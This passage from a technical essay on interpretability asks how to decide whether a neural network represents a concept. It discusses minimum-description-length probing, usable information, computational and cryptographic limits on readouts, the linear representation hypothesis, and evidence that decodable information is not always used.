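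Even the switches illustrate his point. "On" means one arrangement of matter in a wall switch and a different one in a transistor. The program `lambda s:sum(s)>10` is short only because the fine state already records each switch as 0 or 1. A program that started from the positions of atoms would need a separate clause for each type of switch.

However, a long disjunction doesn't always require a long program. "At least 11 are on" is a disjunction of 431,910 settings, but its program takes 144 bits because it can count how many are on instead of listing the settings. Instances of money may also have something in common, such as that people accept them because they expect others to accept them. But a program that starts from atoms would first have to define people, acceptance and expectation, and nobody knows how many bits that would take.

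If the true definition is long, a simplicity rule will tend to select a shorter substitute. For example, defining payment as "coins, notes or cheques change hands" might fit every labelled example but fail for a payment by phone. A short definition doesn't guarantee a useful concept. Fodor mentions the property of being transported to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, which is easy to state but has no use in any science.

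He thought that the special sciences exist because they group events in ways that physics does not, and some true generalisations hold only for those groups. This gives a reason to measure description length from the model's own variables instead of from atoms. A system that has to predict prices would benefit from a variable for payments, and a readout using it could be very short. Whether a particular system has such a variable is an empirical question, and a system with enough computing power to predict the atoms directly might not need one.

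### Minimum-description-length probing

In practice, researchers fix the language by choosing a family of probes and a way to train them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turned this into a measurement. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have a network's activations x₁ to xₙ for n words, and that only Alice has the labels y₁ to yₙ. If both also had a trained probe that gives each label a probability, Alice could send the labels in

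−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits, so an accurate and confident probe makes the message short. But Bob doesn't have the probe, and the cost has to include getting it to him.

Their online code does this without sending the probe. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total number of bits sent is small if a probe can learn the pattern from few examples. Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which adds the information in the probe's weights directly to the total.

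They tested both codes on ELMo, an early language model, with about 950,000 training words and 45 parts of speech. For comparison they used a control task from John Hewitt and Percy Liang, which gives each distinct word a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurs. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising. ELMo's layer 0 represents each word without its context, and the higher layers use context.

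| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Online code, real labels (kilobits) | Online code, random labels (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the code for the random labels was much longer. Across ten probe designs, accuracy in this layer was higher for the random labels or failed to separate the tasks correctly in eight, while the code was shorter for the real labels in all ten. The variational code gave similar results and also removed unnecessary units from the probe. In layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real labels, but 272 and 260 for the random ones.

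A second experiment comes closer to measuring a saving. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's layer 0 and replaced all the weights above it with random ones. These are the online code lengths in kilobits, on a larger set of text:

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1, random weights | Layer 1, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Type of phrase | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |

For parts of speech, the trained layer saved 270 kilobits relative to layer 0, but a layer with random weights saved 168 of those. The random layer mixes in information about neighbouring words, which layer 0 lacks. For types of phrase, the random layer accounts for only 68 of the 579 kilobits saved. Savings relative to layer 0 can reflect both more information and a more convenient form, so comparing the trained layer with the random one better isolates what training contributed.

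This supplies a version of the "ease of extraction" that Pimentel and colleagues asked for. The measure is still an upper limit, because it depends on what a particular kind of probe can learn, and a short code doesn't show that the network uses the information. The measure can also be insensitive. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) applied the method to CoVe, another early language representation, and found indistinguishable code lengths for models whose prediction error (cross-entropy) ranged from 1.9 to 2.5. Researchers still use the method. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), for instance, uses it to look for gender information.

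### Penalties on interpretation maps

The same idea can apply to maps that must respect interventions. Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, proposed it for the older question of which computation a physical system performs. An interpretation must match the system's states with those of an abstract machine and get the counterfactuals right. Among interpretations that do both, Millhouse favours those with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity.

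The experiments of Sutter and colleagues on language models offer some support for this. Their most complex maps matched the algorithm to the largest Pythia model even before the model was trained, but maps with one or two layers achieved a perfect match only later in training, so the complexity needed for a match fell as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy, and they note that the earlier debate over probes never settled the question. Minimum description length can weigh the two, since it measures both in bits, but their relative weight depends on the code that researchers choose for the maps.

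Gauderis and colleagues divide the complexity of explaining a network into two parts. Representation complexity is the length of the description of the network's components and how they connect, and interpretation complexity is the length of the description of how those components correspond to human concepts. A readout belongs to the interpretation part. Rewriting a network in simpler components can make interpretation harder, for example if it replaces components that a linear map could match to human concepts with ones that need a non-linear map. They prove that a rewriting shortens the total description only if it shortens the representation part by at least as much as it lengthens the interpretation part. They report that recent work has mostly reduced representation complexity and explored interpretation complexity less, and they propose choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions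 to the kinds of structure people expect to understand, such as sparse structure. This guarantees a network that is easier to understand only if the code ranks networks in the same order as their actual difficulty for people.

Tests of causal abstraction do not yet routinely penalize complex maps. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its metric alone does not rule out gerrymandered maps that are complex enough to pass, and leaves parsimony to future work.

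A penalty on complexity would also not have ruled out the spurious carry variables that Sutter, Yao and colleagues found, because the map for "carry three" had the same form and the same number of adjustable parameters as the map for "carry ten".

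## Requiring the function to be computable at reasonable cost

A readout can have a short description and still take longer than the age of the universe to run. Requiring a readout to be computable does not exclude such cases. If the model has finitely many fine-grained states, the requirement excludes no readout, because a program can store the concept's value for every state in a table and look it up.

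In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson makes this point about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person or a program and tries to tell which it is. He assumes that no conversation exceeds 10<sup>20</sup> bits, so a finite table could list a suitable reply to every possible partial conversation. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but computability theory sets no limit on size. Aaronson concludes that anyone who thinks programs cannot pass the test has to argue about resources, such as time, memory and program length. A useful requirement on readouts must limit resources too.

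### The waterfall argument

Putnam and the philosopher John Searle each gave a version of an argument that shows what can happen without such a limit. Suppose a waterfall has n possible starting states, s₁ to sₙ, and the laws of physics turn each into a different final state, t₁ to tₙ. We can list n chess positions, label s₁ with the first position and t₁ with a good move in it, and do the same for the rest. Under these labels, the waterfall turns every position into a good move. Other labels would make it factor numbers or simulate a different waterfall. The conclusion is that what a system computes depends on how an observer chooses to describe it.

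Aaronson replies that to choose a move using the waterfall, someone would have to convert the position on the board into a starting state, let the water fall, and convert the final state back into a move. Whoever wrote the labels needed to know a good move in every position, so the conversion itself already computes the moves. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that uses the waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't, with similar time and memory requirements.

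This is a conjecture, and it assumes a reasonable encoding of the waterfall's states, because someone could otherwise choose an encoding that already contains the right moves. Aaronson answers that every computational problem depends on a choice of encoding. For example, finding the prime factors of a number is trivial if the number is given as a list of its prime factors.

Complexity theorists ran into a similar difficulty when they tried to define the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. They wanted to count a problem as hardest if every other problem in the class could be translated into it. But if the translation can use polynomial time, it can solve the original problem itself, and every problem in the class counts as hardest. Theorists therefore allow the translation only a tiny amount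 of memory. Aaronson concludes that calling two computations equivalent has content only if the translation between them is too weak to solve either problem by itself.

### Whether the model makes the concept cheaper

Aaronson's reply suggests a test for the attribution question. If the model supplies the concept, access to the model should make the concept cheaper to compute:

time saving = (steps from the raw input) − (steps from the model's state).

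The system that stores the twenty switch positions like a photograph saves no computation. The system with a running count replaces about twenty additions with one comparison. If Aaronson's conjecture is right, using the waterfall to play chess saves no computation. The alignment map in the proof by Sutter and colleagues also saves none, because the map itself runs the proposed algorithm.

The comparison also needs a limit on program length, since otherwise the fastest program for almost any concept is an enormous lookup table. With that limit, comparing running times can lead to a very different conclusion from comparing description lengths. In the earlier chess example, a model that had stored the answer saved at most a few thousand bits, but it could save around 10<sup>60</sup> steps, Aaronson's rough figure for playing perfectly on an ordinary board.

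By the same argument as for description length, the time saving cannot exceed the number of steps the model takes, provided the length limit leaves room for the model's learned weights. Under a tighter limit, a program starting from the raw input might have to repeat the training, and the saving could then include work done during training.

### Usable information

Finding the fastest program is rarely possible, so researchers usually fix a set of readers and measure how well the best of them does. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, call this set a predictive family, written V. Each member f takes an observation x and gives a probability to each possible value y of the variable of interest. The uncertainty left for the best reader in the family is

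H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X) = inf<sub>f in V</sub> E[−log₂ f\[x\](y)],

where E is the average over cases and "inf" is the lowest value that members of V can reach or approach. Write H<sub>V</sub>(Y | ∅) for the same quantity when the reader gets no observation. The usable information is the difference:

I<sub>V</sub>(X → Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y | ∅) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X).

The family V must always let a reader ignore the observation, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every function, usable information equals mutual information.

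Suppose all settings of the twenty switches are equally likely, and a reader may look at only one stored value before giving a probability for "at least 11 are on". Before looking, the reader has 0.977 bits of uncertainty. Looking at one switch reduces this a little, because the concept holds in 50% of settings where that switch is on and 32% of settings where it is off.

| What the system stores | Mutual information (bits) | Usable information (bits) |
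|---|---|---|
| Twenty switch positions | 0.977 | 0.023 |
| Twenty positions and a running count | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| A random code number for the setting, as twenty binary digits | 0.977 | Almost 0 |

All three systems have the same mutual information but differ in usable information, which depends on the reader. A reader that can add up twenty values gets all 0.977 bits from the stored positions, so for that reader the photograph is as useful as the count.

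Usable information is also an average, so it can hide failures in rare cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases that is negative when the reader would have done better ignoring the observation.

### What processing can add

The data-processing inequality says that no function t of an observation X can have more mutual information with Y than X has:

I(Y; t(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

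A representation never contains more information than its input. Pimentel and colleagues use this theorem to show that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT.

Using trained probes, Pimentel and colleagues estimated that BERT's activations for Turkish carry 0.13 bits less information about parts of speech than a fixed list of numbers for each word. The true amount cannot be lower, because the activations determine the word. They attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data.

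Usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an intercepted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans before and after decryption, but a reader who knows only ordinary language can learn about the plans only from the decrypted text. Decryption therefore creates usable information, and a network's layers can do the same.

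Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the theorem about BERT but conclude that probing should not aim to measure mutual information. They point out that giving each sentence its own integer would preserve as much mutual information as BERT does, although BERT's activations are clearly more useful. Their method measures what a representation R adds to a baseline B:

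I<sub>V</sub>(R → Y | B) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y | B) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | B, R).

They train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the representation together, then subtract the first result from the second. This avoids penalising a layer for dropping information the baseline already supplies. They tried it on ELMo, the early language model from the description-length experiments, with each word's context-free representation as the baseline. When they probed the baseline and the higher layers separately, layer 1 beat the baseline by 0.20 bits on parts of speech and layer 2 by 0.16. With the baseline included in both probes, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. Much of the apparent loss in layer 2 was information the baseline already had.

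This comes close to asking whether one can drop the waterfall. But the baseline contains only one word, so some of the gain may come from neighbouring words, which even a layer with random weights mixes in. A full test would give the baseline probe the whole sentence and enough computing power to use it.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) extends the idea to comparisons between networks. In a procedure called stitching, researchers train a small map from a layer of network A to a layer of network B, then let the rest of B finish the task. Almudévar and Ortega prove that the resulting increase in B's prediction error equals the usable information about the answer that B's layer has beyond what A's layer offers. If the error falls, this information is zero. Information counts as usable here if the rest of B can extract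 it, either directly or through one of the permitted maps.

Almudévar and Ortega made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image-recognition networks, none of them transformers. Stitching often worked better in one direction than the other, since a layer that has discarded information cannot replace one that kept it. They also measured how well one layer could reconstruct another. Every pair looked at least as similar when they allowed rescaling as well as rotations and reflections, and at least as similar again when they allowed any linear map plus a constant. Whether two models represent a concept in the same way therefore depends on which transformations the reader can use. Almudévar and Ortega consider it useful that people can choose a reader to suit their application. That seems right for engineering, but it leaves the attribution question open until someone justifies a choice.

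### Describing, running and finding a readout

A readout can be costly in three ways:

- Describing it takes a certain number of bits.
- Running it on one fine state takes a certain number of steps.
- Finding it takes labelled examples and computation.

Public-key encryption shows how much these costs can differ. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it requires a private key. Suppose a system encrypts the number of switches that are on by cubing it, dividing by 33 and storing the remainder. If 13 switches are on, 13³ = 2,197, so the system stores 19. Raising 19 to the seventh power and again taking the remainder after division by 33 recovers 13. The 3 and 33 are public, and the 7 is private. With the private key built in, the readout is `lambda k:k**7%33>10`, which takes 152 bits.

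Anyone could find the 7 by trial and error, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. They also mix random digits into each message, because otherwise an outsider could encrypt all 21 possible counts and see which one matched. With these precautions, encryption is meant to be a one-way function for anyone without the private key, meaning it is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse. Modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist.

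| Readout | Describing it | Running it | Finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table for randomly assigned code numbers | About a million bits | One lookup | Requires a label for almost every setting |
| Encrypting every possible message until one matches | A few thousand bits | Infeasible | Easy for anyone who knows the public key |
| Decrypting with the private key built in | A few thousand bits | A fraction of a second | Infeasible from labels |

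We should not expect training to find the last readout, even with unlimited labels. Anyone with the public key can produce as many labelled examples as they like by choosing counts and encrypting them. If gradient descent could turn those examples into a fast and accurate readout, it would break the encryption. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* uses this kind of argument to show that several classes of fairly simple functions are infeasible to learn from examples, whatever form the learner's answer takes. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* shows that letting the learner choose which cases to label does not help with many such classes, under assumptions such as the difficulty of factoring certain large numbers.

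The difficulty is producing a program that both fits the data and runs fast, rather than getting enough data. By Valiant's bound from the discussion of simplicity, about 347,000 labels on randomly drawn cases would make people 99% sure that every program under 5,000 bits that fits them is right about at least 99% of cases. Because a fast program that fits is hard to find even with that much data, a failed probe doesn't rule out a readout that is short, fast and correct.

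### Facts that outsiders cannot read

Limiting computation can also exclude too much. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Suppose the system guarding the vault works entirely on encrypted sensor data and sends encrypted commands to a lock that has the private key. One of its encrypted numbers records whether the diamond is present, and the lock seals the building if the diamond is missing. The system plainly uses this information, but outsiders would need an infeasible amount of computation to read it. A limit based on what outsiders can compute would wrongly imply that the model lacks the concept.

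*homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* extends this to a conscious digital mind that runs in encrypted form. It argues that moving the private key away a centimetre at a time, and finally destroying it, would not end the consciousness at any step. If so, the computer's physical state determines what the mind believes, but nobody could efficiently work out those beliefs from that state. One can reject this conclusion by denying that digital computers can be conscious. The vault example is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on consciousness.

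The essay also mentions the claim that a rock carries out every computation, and the reply that only computationally realistic interpretations count. A limit on computation could exclude the rock and the waterfall without excluding the encrypted system, because the private key makes a short, fast readout of that system possible, even if outsiders can't find it. Decrypting one number takes much less computation than working out from video whether the diamond is there. If Aaronson's conjecture is right, no readout of the waterfall reduces the computation needed to play chess. Attributing a concept to a model should therefore depend on how long the readout's description is and how much computation it takes to run. The difficulty of finding the readout matters to people who want to extract the concept, and they may fail even though the model has it.

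Outsiders may also be able to use the model's own machinery instead of a key. In an interchange intervention, researchers copy the encrypted number from one run into another and see whether the lock seals the building. From this they can tell whether the diamond was present in the first run. The method works only while something decrypts the commands, and only for facts that affect observable behaviour.

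A model trained in the ordinary way seems unlikely to encrypt its own states, partly because of the extra computation. *Secure homes for digital people* estimates that indistinguishability obfuscation, a stronger form of protection, would slow computation by a factor of around ten billion, and suggests that homomorphic encryption could be much faster. A more likely problem is that the model spreads a fact over many activations, which later layers can combine but a simple probe can't.

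Some human concepts also take a lot of computation from any starting point. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) argues that most of the problems posed by the main moral theories are intractable in general, and uses a salad bar as an illustration. If ingredients can clash, finding the best salad from 30 ingredients means considering 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take 34 years at one per second. A fixed limit on running time might exclude "the best possible salad" as a concept, even though people understand it. The time-saving test is more lenient, because a model that had already found the best salad and stored the answer would pass. But people usually settle for a good salad, so a readout meant to match their judgments might need much less computation than one that matches the definition.

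### Growth rates and a single model

Complexity theory mostly describes how the computation needed grows as problems get larger, while a trained network has one fixed size. For a panel with n switches, counting takes about n steps and a lookup table has 2<sup>n</sup> entries, so the table soon becomes too large to store as n grows. With twenty switches, however, it fits in 128 kilobytes. Even the 10<sup>60</sup> steps needed for perfect chess on an 8 × 8 board are a constant, which counts as polynomial time.

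The usual notation also leaves out constant factors. Stenseke explains that it reduces 4n + n³ steps to n³, and that the time needed can differ by a polynomial amount between reasonable types of computer. Such differences rarely matter when comparing polynomial with exponential growth, but they could determine whether a probe takes too much computation to use.

Aaronson concedes that constant factors can make a statement about growth irrelevant to a particular case, but argues that this happens rarely enough that such statements should be taken seriously until someone shows otherwise. His argument supports treating well-designed encryption as unreadable, but doesn't help much in choosing between two probes for one layer.

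If we treat the network as one member of a growing family, the answer depends on which family we choose. Aaronson asks whether 432,150 is composite. People find this very hard to tell for large numbers in general, but easy for those that end in 0. Similarly, a network could belong to a family with more switches, more layers or longer prompts, and the computation needed for a readout might grow differently in each.

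Usable information avoids this problem because researchers can choose a specific set of probes for their network. They still have to choose how powerful the probes may be. A probe allowed to store a 128-kilobyte table could recover "at least 11 are on" even from the randomly coded panel. The limits on a readout therefore have to be specific numbers of operations, bits of memory and labelled examples.

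## Requiring the concept to be linearly decodable

In practice, researchers most often limit a readout by restricting its form. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. For a layer with activations a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>d</sub>, it answers yes if

w<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + ... + w<sub>d</sub>a<sub>d</sub> > t.

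Training sets the weights and the threshold t from labelled examples. A concept is linearly decodable if some weights and threshold give its value in every fine state, although researchers usually accept a probe that is right nearly all the time. If we treat the d activations as a point in d-dimensional space, the weights define a direction, and the probe measures how far along that direction the point lies.

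A weighted sum seems too simple to do much of the computation needed to identify a concept. If a probe can detect whether the diamond is in the vault from a weighted sum of activations, the network has presumably already done the harder computation, such as recognising a diamond in the video. A network can also use a concept in this form directly. Each unit in the next layer typically computes a weighted sum and then applies a simple function such as the ReLU, so a single unit with the probe's weights could pass the concept on.

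The restriction makes most sense if networks tend to store concepts this way. The linear representation hypothesis says that they do, with each concept corresponding to a direction in the space of activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the strong version as

h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + ...,

where h(x) stands for the activations on input x, each φ is the direction for one concept, and each α is how strongly that concept is present. The weak version makes the claim for only some concepts.

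*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons to expect linear encoding. Much of a network's computation consists of weighted sums, which can handle directions with little distortion. Layer normalisation also repeatedly rescales the activations, and a concept stored as a direction survives this better than one stored as a size. Sutter and colleagues, however, see no reason to assume linear encoding in advance, because networks compute non-linear functions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a layer can store and read out linearly can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, so lack of room is not a strong objection to linear encoding.

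### Linear concepts on the panel

If a system stores the twenty switch positions as 0s and 1s, "at least 11 are on" passes. Every switch gets a weight of 1, and the threshold is 10. "An even number are on" fails, even though the program `lambda s:sum(s)%2<1` takes only 152 bits and is about as fast as counting. To see why, leave switches 3 to 20 off and vary the first two:

- even: 00 and 11
- odd: 10 and 01

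For two switches, the weighted sums for 00 and 11 add up to w₁ + w₂, and so do the sums for 10 and 01. A linear probe for evenness would need both even settings to have sums above the threshold t, for a total of more than 2t, and both odd settings to have sums at or below t, for a total of at most 2t. The two totals are equal, so no linear probe can do this. With all twenty switches, the best linear probe for evenness is right for only about 59% of settings.

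Linearity also excludes "at least 11 but no more than 16 are on", whose description length differs from that of the intended concept by only 24 bits. The average weighted sum over all settings with k switches on is k times the average weight. To cross the threshold between 10 and 11, this average has to rise with k, so it cannot drop back below the threshold at 17. If the system instead stores a randomly assigned code number for each setting, "at least 11 are on" is almost certainly not linearly decodable, though it is still definable.

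At most 2<sup>400</sup> of the 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> concepts are linearly decodable. By Valiant's bound, about 2,820 random labels would therefore make people 99% sure that every linear readout that fits the labels is right on at least 90% of settings. This is progress on the selection question, but "switch 7 is on" is also linearly decodable, with a weight of 1 for switch 7 and 0 for the others. If switch 7 matches the concept in every labelled case, requiring linear decodability does not distinguish the two.

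Requiring linear decodability helps less with the attribution question here, because a weighted sum is enough to count to eleven, so the system that only stores the positions still passes. A successful probe is better evidence when the concept, like evenness, is not linear in the raw input.

### Thousands of activations

The limit of 2<sup>400</sup> depends on there being only twenty activations. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how the number of linear concepts grows. Take N states with d activations each, and suppose they are in general position, which means that no flat boundary passes through more than d of them. The number of yes/no labellings that a linear probe can fit is then

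2 × \[C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + ... + C(N−1, d)\],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 states. It can fit exactly half of all labellings of 8,194 states, but fewer than one in 10<sup>16</sup> labellings of 9,000 states.

So a linear probe can fit 1,000 labels whether they are correct, wrong or random, and still give any answers we like on another 3,097 states. One linear readout could agree with the intended concept on every labelled state and reverse it on those 3,097, much like the grue-like readout g. Linear probes can still fit only a tiny share of the concepts on the whole panel, at most about 2<sup>38,700</sup> of them. But to guarantee 90% accuracy, the bound now requires labels on about 268,000 randomly chosen states instead of 2,820. Training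 may happen to favour the intended readout with far fewer labels, but that would be due to the training method.

A network can get from twenty switches to thousands of activations without learning anything. Take two switches and add one unit, h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. Then

x₁ + x₂ − 2h

is 1 if exactly one switch is on and 0 if neither or both are. The four settings were the corners of a flat square, with the even settings at opposite corners. The extra unit lifts one corner out of the plane, and a flat boundary can then separate even from odd.

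Every concept on the panel is also almost certainly linearly decodable from a layer that computes 1,048,575 random weighted sums of the input, adds a random constant to each and applies a smooth non-linear function. The function has to be non-linear because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. A wide untrained layer can therefore make a concept linearly decodable even if it was not linearly decodable from the input, so a probe on a trained layer has to beat probes on both the input and an untrained layer.

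### Control tasks and correlated concepts

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, such as the one with random parts of speech, to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning rather than from the representation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. Voita and Titov later trained non-linear probes on ELMo, and their results give selectivities of −2.6 percentage points in layer 0, 5.6 in layer 1 and 7.9 in layer 2.

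Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network that took ELMo's context-free word representations as input. Probes on this network identified parts of speech about as accurately as probes on ELMo's layer 2, so accuracy alone doesn't show that training added anything. But the probes on the untrained network were much less selective, which suggests that they relied more on recognising individual words.

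Random labels do not cleanly isolate the probe's contribution, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By this measure, it was the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a representation may itself make word identity easy to read, which helps the probe with random labels too.

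Control tasks also address only memorisation. A probe may instead pick up something that goes along with the concept, as switch 7 did. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows how accuracy can miss this. Let T be 1 if the concept holds and 0 if not, let N be the same for some other attribute, and compare two scores:

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1.

If α is 0.5, s₂ is at least 1 when the concept holds and at most 0.5 when it doesn't. Both scores therefore separate the cases perfectly, but s₂ also changes when only N changes.

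Klein measured how much this happens in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Linear probes were trained to tell whether a restaurant review praised the service, on reviews in which opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on reviews that people had rewritten to change only the opinion of the food. Among probes as accurate as the best one, these edits moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service in Qwen, and by 25% to 63% in Gemma. In Qwen, changing a person's gender moved the scores of probes that told surgeons from nurses by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two occupations.

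Most of this came from the training examples. When the two attributes were unrelated in training, the average shift was small in most settings. For example, references to the writer, such as "I" and "my", are about equally common in positive and negative product reviews, but probes came to rely on them when the training sample paired them with one kind of review.

It helps to choose probes by their accuracy on cases where the two attributes disagree. In Qwen, this reduced the average effect of the food edits from 69% of the gap to 54%. Including probes trained after removing the directions associated with food reduced it to 34%. Neither change lowered accuracy much. But someone has to think of the rival attribute first and have labels for cases where it disagrees with the concept. For the panel, one labelled setting with switch 7 on and fewer than 11 switches on would be enough.

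### How networks encode concepts

Even if people could always select the right linear readout, the requirement would be too strict if networks stored many concepts in other ways. The evidence on this depends heavily on which concept and network researchers examine. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) objects that the weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are represented linearly, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can reply to any counterexample that the claim never covered that concept. The survey recommends that each claim name its model, layer, concept and dataset.

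Their survey includes an example of why the choice of concept matters. Researchers trained a model on records of Othello games, then probed it for the state of the board. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were right only 62% to 75% of the time, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% accuracy in a middle layer.

A piece is black if it belongs to the player about to move and it is black's turn, or if neither is true. This has the same form as "an even number are on" for two switches. The network can therefore store ownership and turn as directions while colour fails the linear test, even though colour is the concept a spectator would name first. The requirement then excludes a human concept that can be computed in one easy step from the concepts the network stores.

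Frequency in the training text also seems to matter. Lee and colleagues report that Jack Merullo and others searched GPT-J and OLMo 7B for linear maps from one thing's representation to that of a related thing. They tended to find such maps for pairs that often occur together, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives.

Some networks store information in a clearly non-linear way. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and has to hold the whole sequence in a single list of activations. All the networks learned the task, with the smallest repeating 95% of sequences perfectly. Csordás and colleagues then tried to replace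 individual symbols in the stored sequence, under two hypotheses about where the network kept them:

| Number of activations | Success if each position has its own set of directions | Success if each position has its own scale |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

The small networks seem to store symbols somewhat as a decimal number stores digits. The number 0.37 holds both a 3 and a 7, but at different scales, and reading the 7 requires subtracting the 3 first, which a single threshold cannot do. The larger networks had room to give each position its own directions and did so. With 256 activations, directions for pairs of neighbouring symbols worked 97% of the time. The results from the small networks refute the strong version of the hypothesis for recurrent networks, but those from the larger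 networks suggest that linear storage becomes more common when there is room for it.

Days of the week are an intermediate case. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the seven days in order around a circle, and do the same with the twelve months. They located the circle with two weighted sums, which they trained to give

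cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7)

for day number k. Engels and colleagues call the circle linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane, but it needs two directions instead of one.

Individual days still pass the linear test, since a straight line can separate one corner of a heptagon from the other six. "The day is at the weekend" also passes, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours. "The day's name begins with T" fails within the plane of the circle, because Tuesday and Thursday are not neighbours. Of the 128 ways to sort the seven days into yes and no, 44 pass, which matches Cover's formula for seven points in two dimensions.

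A neat shape can also mislead people about what it represents. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle also recorded the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart.

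They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and changed its activations. Moving the day halfway to its neighbour on the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction outside the circle's plane moved it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so the model did have a useful direction for time of day, but not where the circle suggested. Small changes affected the output little near a day and much more between days, so the seven days behaved more like separate states than points on a continuous ring.

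Barez and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. This seems right, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence that a concept is missing.

### Decodable but not used

A successful linear probe does not show that the network uses the concept either, because linear decodability does not depend on what happens to the activations afterwards. Su and Zhang (2026) give a short proof in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*. Suppose a representation consists of two independent numbers, M and Z, and a classifier's answer depends only on whether Z is positive. A linear probe can read M perfectly, but changing M never changes the answer.

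Training puts little pressure on a network to discard information it doesn't use. Sevetlidis points out that if a representation allows optimal prediction, it still does after an irrelevant variable is added. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so details of the input can persist unless a later layer removes them. A concept may also be decodable only because it correlates with something the network does use, or because a wide layer happened to make it linearly decodable.

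A network can even fail to use information it needs. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to choose the right value from competing candidates. In one condition, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model answered incorrectly, 37 times the chance rate.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a probe reads with what a model uses. They applied to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct a probe for whether a factual statement is true. They also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features with only a few active at once, to get 16,384 features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's choice of "True" or "False" was most sensitive, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

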